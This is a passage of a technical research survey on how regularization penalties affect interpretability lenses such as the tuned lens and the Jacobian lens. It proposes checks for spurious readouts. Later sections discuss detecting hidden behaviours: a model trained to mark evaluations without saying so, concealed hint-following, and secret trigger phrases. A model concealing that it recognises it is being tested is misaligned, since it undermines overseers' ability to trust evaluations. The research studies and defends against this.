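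Suppose we penalize a tuned lens by pulling its matrix towards the identity and its constant vector towards zero. With no penalty it is the tuned lens, and with an extremely strong one it is the logit lens, so Gurnee and colleagues' results for the two lenses cover both ends of the range. The tuned lens agrees better with the output, while the logit lens recovers more intermediates. Cross-validating on output agreement would therefore favor the tuned lens's end, which is less faithful as measured by recovery. Nobody has published the scores in between, so a moderate penalty could still recover the most intermediates.

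Belrose and colleagues reached a more favorable view of the tuned lens in their own causal test. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output and found that removing them from the model's activations also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model. This is consistent with the later comparison, because a lens can depend on directions that matter to the model and still assign "Mars" a poor direction or rank "red" above "Mars".

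### Why regression runs ahead of the computation

A regression lens estimates the final layer's contents from the current activation. If the model is about to compute "red" from "Mars", then an activation containing "Mars" is good evidence for "red", and a well-fitted lens will output "red". A derivative instead measures what would change if "Mars" became slightly stronger and everything else stayed the same. Such a small change will rarely switch a later computation on or off, so the main effect is slightly more "Mars" in later layers.

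For example, let $m$ be the strength of "Mars" in the activation, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The residual stream carries $m$ to the final layer unchanged, and a later layer adds one unit of "red" if $m$ exceeds 0.5. The regression slopes are then 1 for "Mars" and 1 for "red", while the derivatives are 1 and 0. A ridge penalty towards zero multiplies both regression slopes by the same factor, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the regression lens rank "Mars" above "red".

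The argument depends on the later layers working somewhat like a switch. If the amount of "red" rose in proportion to $m$, its derivative would also be 1, and the J-lens would show the answer early too. So the contrast between the two lenses has to be tested by experiment, and it could be weaker in some layers or tasks than in others.

### A case where prediction picks the wrong penalty

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) varies the ridge penalty and measures both prediction and causal effect. The network's inputs come from a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. A linear probe reads the network's "belief", the probability it assigns to each state. Because this process is known, one can calculate exactly how the output should change if the belief changes.

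The paper steers 20 random starting beliefs towards certainty about each state, at 20 steering strengths, and compares the actual change in output with the correct one. Without a penalty, the probe predicts beliefs best, but steering along its directions has almost no effect. As $\lambda$ grows, the prediction error rises steadily, while the intervention error first falls and then rises. At the $\lambda$ with the lowest intervention error, steering mostly has the right effect and works about as well as a method trained directly on interventions, but the prediction error is more than ten times that of the unpenalized probe. Choosing $\lambda$ by prediction error would therefore have selected no penalty, and so directions with almost no effect on the output.

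For example, let $z$ be a concept and $u$ an independent signal, each with variance 1. The activation has two coordinates, $h_1 = z + u$ and $h_2 = 0.1u$, and the later layers use only $h_1$. Because $z = h_1 - 10h_2$, the unpenalized probe recovers the concept perfectly but points almost entirely along $h_2$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Prediction error | Change in $h_1$ per unit step along the probe |
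|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

In this example, a stronger penalty always makes steering more effective. In a real network, a very strong penalty produces a direction that includes everything correlated with the concept, which may be why the intervention error eventually rises again.

This result supports using a penalty for regression lenses intended for editing. It is weaker evidence for using one with the J-lens, because a derivative already gives little weight to directions that the later layers don't use.

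### Choosing the penalty by recovery or causal effect

If output agreement is the wrong score, the penalty could instead be chosen by how often the readout recovers labeled intermediates. But it would be circular to use the same prompts to choose the penalty and to report its recovery rate. Suppose 20 penalties all have a true recovery rate of 50 percent and we test each on 50 prompts. If the results were independent, the best would average about 63 percent by chance. Neighboring penalties give similar readouts, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the selected penalty's score would still be biased upwards.

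A penalty tuned on one kind of concept may also be wrong for another, and the concepts that matter most to a user, such as an intention to deceive, usually have no labels to tune on. Tuning can transfer, however. Ayonrinde and Lindsey tuned the cluster weights of the J++-lens on labeled intermediates, and the lens still revealed unrelated hidden behaviors.

Causal effect is a closer measure of faithfulness, but the result depends on how the effect is scored. Measuring how much an ablation changes the output doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but a direction can score well for the wrong reason, such as containing part of the answer's vector. Swaps are a more specific test because they have to produce a particular new answer, but they require prompts where that answer is known.

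The settings that give the best recovery can also differ from those that give the largest causal effect. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the recipe with slightly better recovery took derivatives at the second-to-last layer, while holding the attention patterns fixed during differentiation could increase the effect of ablations.

A causal score should come from the model's behavior, not from the probe. Gao and colleagues report that steering reached its target in every case, but the target was a probability computed by the same probe that supplied the steering direction. For a linear probe, a formula gives the step needed to reach any such target, so this success rate is weak evidence about the model. They also had an AI judge score the generated text for sentiment and quality, which is a better test, but they used it to compare RAPTOR with another method, not to compare penalties.

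### Fixing the penalty in advance

Choosing a setting before seeing any results avoids the selection bias. *U-Space* (2026), which uses a Jacobian lens to study uncertainty in language models, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth and also reports results for all other layers. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) estimates its J-lens on Wikipedia text, separately from its labeled data. It uses labeled examples to choose which tokens to track, but fixes that choice before the evaluation.

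A fixed penalty can be a poor choice, though. For each probe, Gao and colleagues tried 100 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude and chose among them using validation data. Averaged over layers, the tuned probes were 3.52 percentage points more accurate than probes with $\lambda$ fixed at one divided by the number of training examples. The researchers also refitted the probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data, and measured how similar the resulting directions were. The median cosine similarity was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with the fixed penalty.

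Stability alone is also not enough to choose a penalty, because a strong enough penalty can make almost any estimate stable by making it depend less on the data. In the same experiments, subtracting the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it gave directions that were more stable on average than RAPTOR's, but the resulting classifier was 7.15 points less accurate.

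In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) use ridge regression to select informative layers. They explain that the regression would be ill-conditioned without the ridge penalty, and they list the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, among the settings that can affect performance. But their published sweeps vary other settings, so readers can't tell how much the selected layers depend on $\lambda$.

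For a J-lens, a penalty of zero is a sensible default because little sampling error remains after a few hundred prompts. Shrinkage can be estimated from two lenses, each fitted on half the corpus, without labels or output predictions. This estimate is a reasonable upper limit on the shrinkage that sampling noise can justify.

### A workable procedure

The following procedure combines these precautions through nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the penalty and an outer loop tests that choice on data not used to make it. Anthropic has released the prompts for its six test sets, so anyone can run the procedure on an open model.

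1. **Fix the design first.** Decide on the type of lens, the shrinkage target, the scaling of the coordinates, the layers, the list of penalties and the score before looking at any readouts. Include a penalty of zero. The documentation for *JLD* also recommends storing the list of fitting data, the random seed, the model checkpoint and the configuration with the lens.

2. **Separate the text from the tasks.** Fit one lens per penalty on ordinary documents that contain none of the test prompts. For a regression lens, keep some whole documents aside to check its prediction error.

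3. **Hold out whole kinds of task.** Choose the penalty on five of the six test sets and evaluate it on the sixth, then repeat this until each set has been held out once. This tests transfer to a new kind of concept, which a random split of prompts would not. The lenses don't need refitting for each round, so the extra cost is small.

4. **Score recovery and swaps together.** Include control questions that a swap should leave unchanged, such as the capital of Germany after a swap between France and China, and null tests in which the concept is absent.

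5. **Prefer the better-tested end when scores are close.** For a J-lens, take the weakest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. Statisticians often take the strongest such penalty instead, and that may suit a regression lens better, given how poorly unpenalized probes did at steering.

6. **Adjust the penalty if the final fit uses more data.** Sampling error falls as data are added, so the penalty should fall too. Gao and colleagues multiply $\lambda$ by the old number of examples divided by the new one. Going from 800 documents of similar length to 1,000 would turn a $\lambda$ of 0.05 into 0.04.

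7. **Report every penalty, not only the winner.** For each one, give the recovery score, the success rate of swaps, the damage to control questions and the agreement with the output, and list the top tokens for any readout that supports a conclusion. Two versions of OmniLens with almost identical KL divergence disagreed about the top token a fifth of the time, so a flat error curve doesn't guarantee that the words stay the same.

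## Can a penalty create or hide an apparent latent prediction?

A penalty can create or hide an apparent latent prediction. In the failed replication on GPT-2, keeping only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries produced a false success. The J-lens for GPT-2 small went from beating the logit lens at none of 11 layers to beating it at seven, but only because it then returned filler.

The 60 test prompts produced only nine different top tokens. The surviving entries came from two of the three coordinates where GPT-2 has extremely large activations.

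A lasso penalty on the average Jacobian would have an effect similar to deleting its small entries, because the solution shrinks every entry by a fixed amount and sets any entry smaller than that amount to zero.

### How a lens can stop reading its input

A few large entries can dominate the readout. In the extreme case, only the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ survives, and the lens outputs $J_{ij}h_j$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The final normalization removes the size of this number, so the readout depends on the activation only through the sign of $h_j$. If $h_j$ is an outlier coordinate with the same sign on almost every input, the lens would produce the same list of tokens almost every time. The thresholded matrices kept 1 percent of their 768-by-768 entries, or about 5,900, but they produced only nine different top tokens for 60 prompts, which suggests a milder version of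 the same problem.

A lens can score well even if it lists tokens in nearly the same order for every activation. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, which is often a common one. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the $r$-th most common token's frequency proportional to $1/r$, then the 170 or so most common of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would make up half of all text. A lens that always listed tokens from most to least common would then give the next token a median rank of about 170 without using the activation. The unmodified J-lens did worse in early layers, where its median ranks were in the thousands.

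### The average prediction

A regression lens can list the same tokens at every position even without outlier coordinates. If its matrix is heavily penalized but its constant vector is not, the readout approaches the average prediction for the text used to fit it. Suppose someone fits such a lens to transcripts of safety tests, in which "test" is a common word. The lens might list "test" at every position of every new transcript, and a reader could easily conclude that the model suspects it is being tested.

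In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared Anthropic's tuned lens with the logit lens in early layers. The tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity there, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector. The two lenses assigned very similar directions to each token (cosine similarity of about 0.9), but their top tokens almost never agreed. When the researchers removed the constant vector, the two sets of readouts became nearly identical.

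Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input in these layers. An identity matrix still passes the activation through, but if the constant vector is ten times as long as the activation, adding the activation turns the sum by at most about 6 degrees, and the top-ranked tokens may hardly change. We don't know whether weight decay contributed to this result. A stronger penalty on the matrix alone would also make a regression lens depend less on its input, and cross-validation on output agreement might not rule out such a penalty, because the average prediction is a good guess when nothing better is available.

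### Common words and recurring words

The J-lens has no fitted constant, but the model itself may supply one. In GPT-2, the final normalization adds a fixed vector $\beta$ after rescaling, so the score of token $w$ is

$$u_w^{\top}\,\frac{\Gamma z}{r(z)} + u_w^{\top}\beta,$$

where $z$ is the output of the lens matrix. The second term is the same for every input. The failed replication found that this term has a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency, so frequency accounts for about 43 percent of its variance.

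Subtracting the term worsened the median rank of the model's next token at the first layer from 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. A random ordering of the vocabulary would give a median rank of about 25,000, so without the help of common words the J-lens did worse than chance at that layer. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers with or without the term, so word frequency doesn't explain why it did worse.

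A penalty on the lens matrix does not change the constant term, but it can change how much that term affects the ranking of tokens. Normalization fixes the size of the vector that reaches the unembedding, but the unembedding may respond weakly to some directions. If a penalty turns the output towards those directions, the first term will differ little between tokens and the constant term will determine the ranking. It follows from the formula that the penalized lens would then favor common words, even if the penalty had nothing to do with frequency.

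Long lens vectors can also make a word recur. Suppose that activations vary randomly around zero, equally in all directions. The standard deviation of a token's score is then proportional to the length of its lens vector. If a typical token enters the top ten when its score reaches four standard deviations, a token whose vector is twice as long enters at two of its own standard deviations, which happens about 700 times as often. Such a token will appear in many unrelated top-ten lists. Since a penalty shortens some lens vectors more than others, it can change which words recur.

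Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) show in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* how a preference for one word can look like perception. They trained a small adapter that converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, can take as input in place of words. They then checked whether a lens scored "dog" or "cat" higher on each patch of an image. On photographs of cats, the logit lens scored "dog" higher on the cat's patches until about layer 45 of 78. Anyone who tested only photographs of dogs would have concluded that the lens recognized dogs.

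To correct for this, Lee and colleagues subtracted the rate of "dog" readings on cat patches from the rate on dog patches. A lens that read "dog" on 90 percent of dog patches and 80 percent of cat patches would score only 10 points. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50 and scored zero at some earlier layers.

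A penalty with the identity as its target blends the logit lens into the J-lens, so in this model it could introduce a false "dog" readout. This is an inference, because the experiment did not include a penalized lens, and it may not apply to other models. In three smaller Qwen3 models, the J-lens distinguished the animals only weakly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers.

Recurring words distort the results most when researchers combine lists, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did in their overall rankings. A relevant word such as "whale" may rank high in only a few layers, so a word that ranks moderately high in every layer can place above it in the combined list.

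Deleting every recurring word would be a mistake, though. In Qwen3.6-27B, J-lens lists for poems, crossword clues and other ambiguous text often include Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at identifying the kind of text it was given. The evidence is preliminary, but a filter based only on how often a word appears would have removed a readout that may well be real.

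Trying many penalties also makes it easier to find a suggestive word by accident. With 25 layers, 20 token positions, 10 penalties and the top ten tokens from each list, a researcher has 50,000 entries to search, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. Neighboring lists overlap a lot, so the number of distinct words is much smaller. But someone who accepts any word related to deception, at any layer and any penalty, will probably find one.

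### How a penalty can hide a concept

A concept can make up a small part of an activation and still control what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors in Sonnet 4.5 into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Swapping plain lens vectors succeeded in 88 percent.

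The researchers scaled all the edits to the same size. The lens part was naturally about a quarter as long as the leftover part, so scaling magnified it nearly four times as much. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect per unit of length, but not at its natural size. In a second test, which is more informative about natural size, the researchers swapped the leftover parts while holding the activation's coordinates along the relevant lens vectors at their original values. The success rate fell from 5 percent to zero, so even the leftover part's small effect seems to have passed through the lens directions.

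The pattern was similar but weaker for two-hop questions. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that hint at the intermediate in different ways, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. A sum of 25 lens vectors typically explained 10 to 15 percent of this direction's variance. Over 90 questions, swapping the part explained by the lens vectors gave the intended answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28 percent of the time, but only 6 percent when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

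Truncation by variance could therefore remove what the lens is meant to find. This is an inference from the experiments. The 6 to 7 percent is a share of a single concept's vector, whereas principal component regression ranks directions by their variance over all activations. Truncation will leave the lens part intact if it lies mainly along high-variance directions, but a cutoff that keeps 90 percent of the variance could remove all of it if it lies mainly along low-variance ones. In that case, the lens would still describe most of the activation, but the concept would be missing from the list.

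A ridge penalty on a regression lens carries a milder form of the same risk, because it weakens low-variance directions instead of deleting them. Truncating the average Jacobian by its own singular values carries less of this risk, because it keeps the directions to which the later layers respond most strongly and consistently, even if the activations vary little along them.

The choice of target can also hide a concept. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested Minerva-7B, a model built for Italian and English, on prompts containing a false statement about a fact the model may know. In 29 cases where the model had repeated the falsehood, the true answer was among the J-lens's top ten tokens 25 times and the logit lens's top ten 21 times.

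All four disagreements favored the J-lens, though four cases are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125). On this evidence, a penalty strong enough to turn the J-lens into the logit lens would have hidden the true answer in four of the 25 cases. An analyst might then have concluded that the model never represented it. Davide and Collovà warn against this conclusion for any lens, because a missing signal doesn't show that the concept is absent. The model might represent the concept in a way that doesn't correspond to any single token.

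### What happens when there is nothing to find?

False readings would matter less if the unmodified J-lens rarely produced them, and one pre-registered test offers some reassurance. It applied a published J-lens to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that follows hints in its prompts without saying so. For the control, the tester removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels from the hinted versions. A lens that tended to falsely indicate concealment might still have separated the two labeled groups, but this one did not.

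The lens scored 0.591 on these controls (confidence interval 0.532 to 0.659), which the tester counted as chance. If 0.5 is the score for guessing, the interval lies slightly above it, so the controls may have contained a weak cue. On prompts that did have the hidden property, the lens scored 0.746. A simple word-count detector scored 0.690, and the lens did not beat it by the margin set in advance. The lens therefore showed little sign of falsely indicating hidden behavior, but it did not prove more useful than reading the transcript. The test did not include a penalized lens, which might behave differently on the same controls.

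Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special character to its answer whenever it recognized that it was being evaluated, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The character shows which prompts the model recognized as evaluations, so the researchers could check whether a lens detects that recognition before the character appears.

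The researchers tried 22 ways of scoring J-lens lists, all based on the probabilities the lens gave to words about evaluation, words about real use and unrelated control words. Some versions subtracted the control words' score. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

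Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks. The best of the 22 readouts reached 0.717 but was near chance, at 0.516, on one benchmark. Picking the best readout after seeing the results probably makes 0.717 too optimistic, although the layers were fixed in advance. Subtracting control words can remove a general preference for some kinds of vocabulary, but these results suggest it doesn't make a J-lens a reliable detector.

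On one benchmark, the prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the special character with an AUC of 0.973. A method that detects only the prompt's format could therefore appear to detect the model's beliefs about being tested.

Controls can also expose false detections when researchers compare two models. For each model with a hidden behavior, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results looked like detections when compared with the original model, but not when compared with the control. In one, a method ranked the secret trigger phrase highly, but it ranked the phrase just as highly in the control, which had been trained on the phrase without learning to react to it.

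### Checks on a reported word

These failures have different causes, so no single check catches them all. Five checks together catch most of them, and each applies to a single reported word as well as to an average score.

The simplest test of whether a penalty creates or hides a prediction is to record the word's rank at every penalty strength, from zero to the strongest. It also helps to compute the lens's list in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty. Depending on the method, this limiting list might be the average prediction or the logit lens's list. If the word is near the top of the limiting list but absent when the penalty is zero, the penalty probably supplied it. A word that fades as the penalty grows is harder to interpret, because it could be noise or real content along low-variance directions.

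One can test whether a word comes from the lens instead of the prompt by substituting an activation from a different prompt, at the same layer and a similar position, and seeing whether the word stays on the list. The thresholded GPT-2 lens would probably have failed this test, because swapping activations between prompts should barely have changed its score. The prompts need to share a format, or a difference as trivial as "Answer" versus "Make" could explain the result.

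For a regression lens, one can also shuffle the training data so that each activation is paired with the output for another prompt, then fit the lens again. Shuffling makes $\text{Cov}(y,h)$ zero apart from sampling error, so the refitted lens is little more than its constant vector. Its score on new text is roughly what a constant prediction can achieve, and only a score above that level shows that the original lens uses its input. The J-lens has no such pairs to shuffle, so the mismatch has to be introduced when the lens is used to read activations.

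Comparing a word's rank with the ranks of unrelated words of similar frequency helps show whether the readout just favors common words. Suppose "Mars" ranks 40th. If 99 such words all rank below it, frequency is unlikely to be the explanation. If half of them also appear in the top 60, the rank is very little evidence of a latent prediction. Since frequency explains less than half of the variance in GPT-2's constant term, the comparison words should also be similar to "Mars" in that term and in the length of their lens vectors. The lengths must be recomputed for each penalty.

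A split-half check detects sampling noise by fitting two lenses with the same penalty on separate sets of documents and testing whether both list the word. Disagreement may mean that there were too few documents, or that a truncation cutoff fell between two nearly equal singular values. Agreement is weak evidence that the word is right, because the same outlier coordinates and common words occur in both halves. The thresholded GPT-2 lens might well have passed this check.

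Ablation and swaps detect readable words that the model doesn't use. Davide and Collovà removed the lens direction for the planted falsehood in 25 cases where the J-lens had found the true answer but the model had not given it. Two annotators who did not know which edit produced each output judged that this restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated token or the direction for the true answer did not restore it in any case.

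The same experiment shows why a readout needs this check. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77 percent accuracy at its best layer, but removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers. In the later layers where the researchers used the lens, the probe also wrongly flagged the premises of 5 of 20 true-premise control prompts as false.

The ablation removed the direction for the falsehood, so it confirms that the model was using the falsehood but only indirectly supports the J-lens's reading of the true answer. It also doesn't show that the J-lens is better than the logit lens. Although the two lenses differed in what they revealed, removing their directions for the falsehood had almost the same effect. By an automatic count, the true answer came back in 13 cases with the J-lens's direction removed and in 12 with the logit lens's.

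Lee and colleagues used a stricter set of control directions in GLM-5.2. When they added the Jacobian lens direction for "cat" to the image positions in photographs of dogs, "cat" outscored "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests. This happened at most once with three other directions of the same size: a random one, the unembedding row for "cat", and the difference between average activations for cats and dogs. The edited model still named the dog's color correctly in 11 of 12 tests, so the edit hadn't simply scrambled the image.

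In the smaller Qwen3 models, the same kind of edit changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength, although the models described the unedited images correctly. Lee and colleagues note that a direction in these models can be readable without being able to change the output. A failed edit therefore does not prove that a readout is false.

A penalty generally rotates lens vectors, so the edit should use the direction that the penalized lens assigns to the word. The rotation also makes a random direction a poor control for ablation. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the activation variance on average, while a strong ridge penalty turns lens vectors towards directions that account for much more. Ablating one of those directions removes more of the activation and may do more damage regardless of what the word means. A fairer control is the penalized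 direction for an unrelated word, chosen so that the activations vary by about the same amount along both directions.
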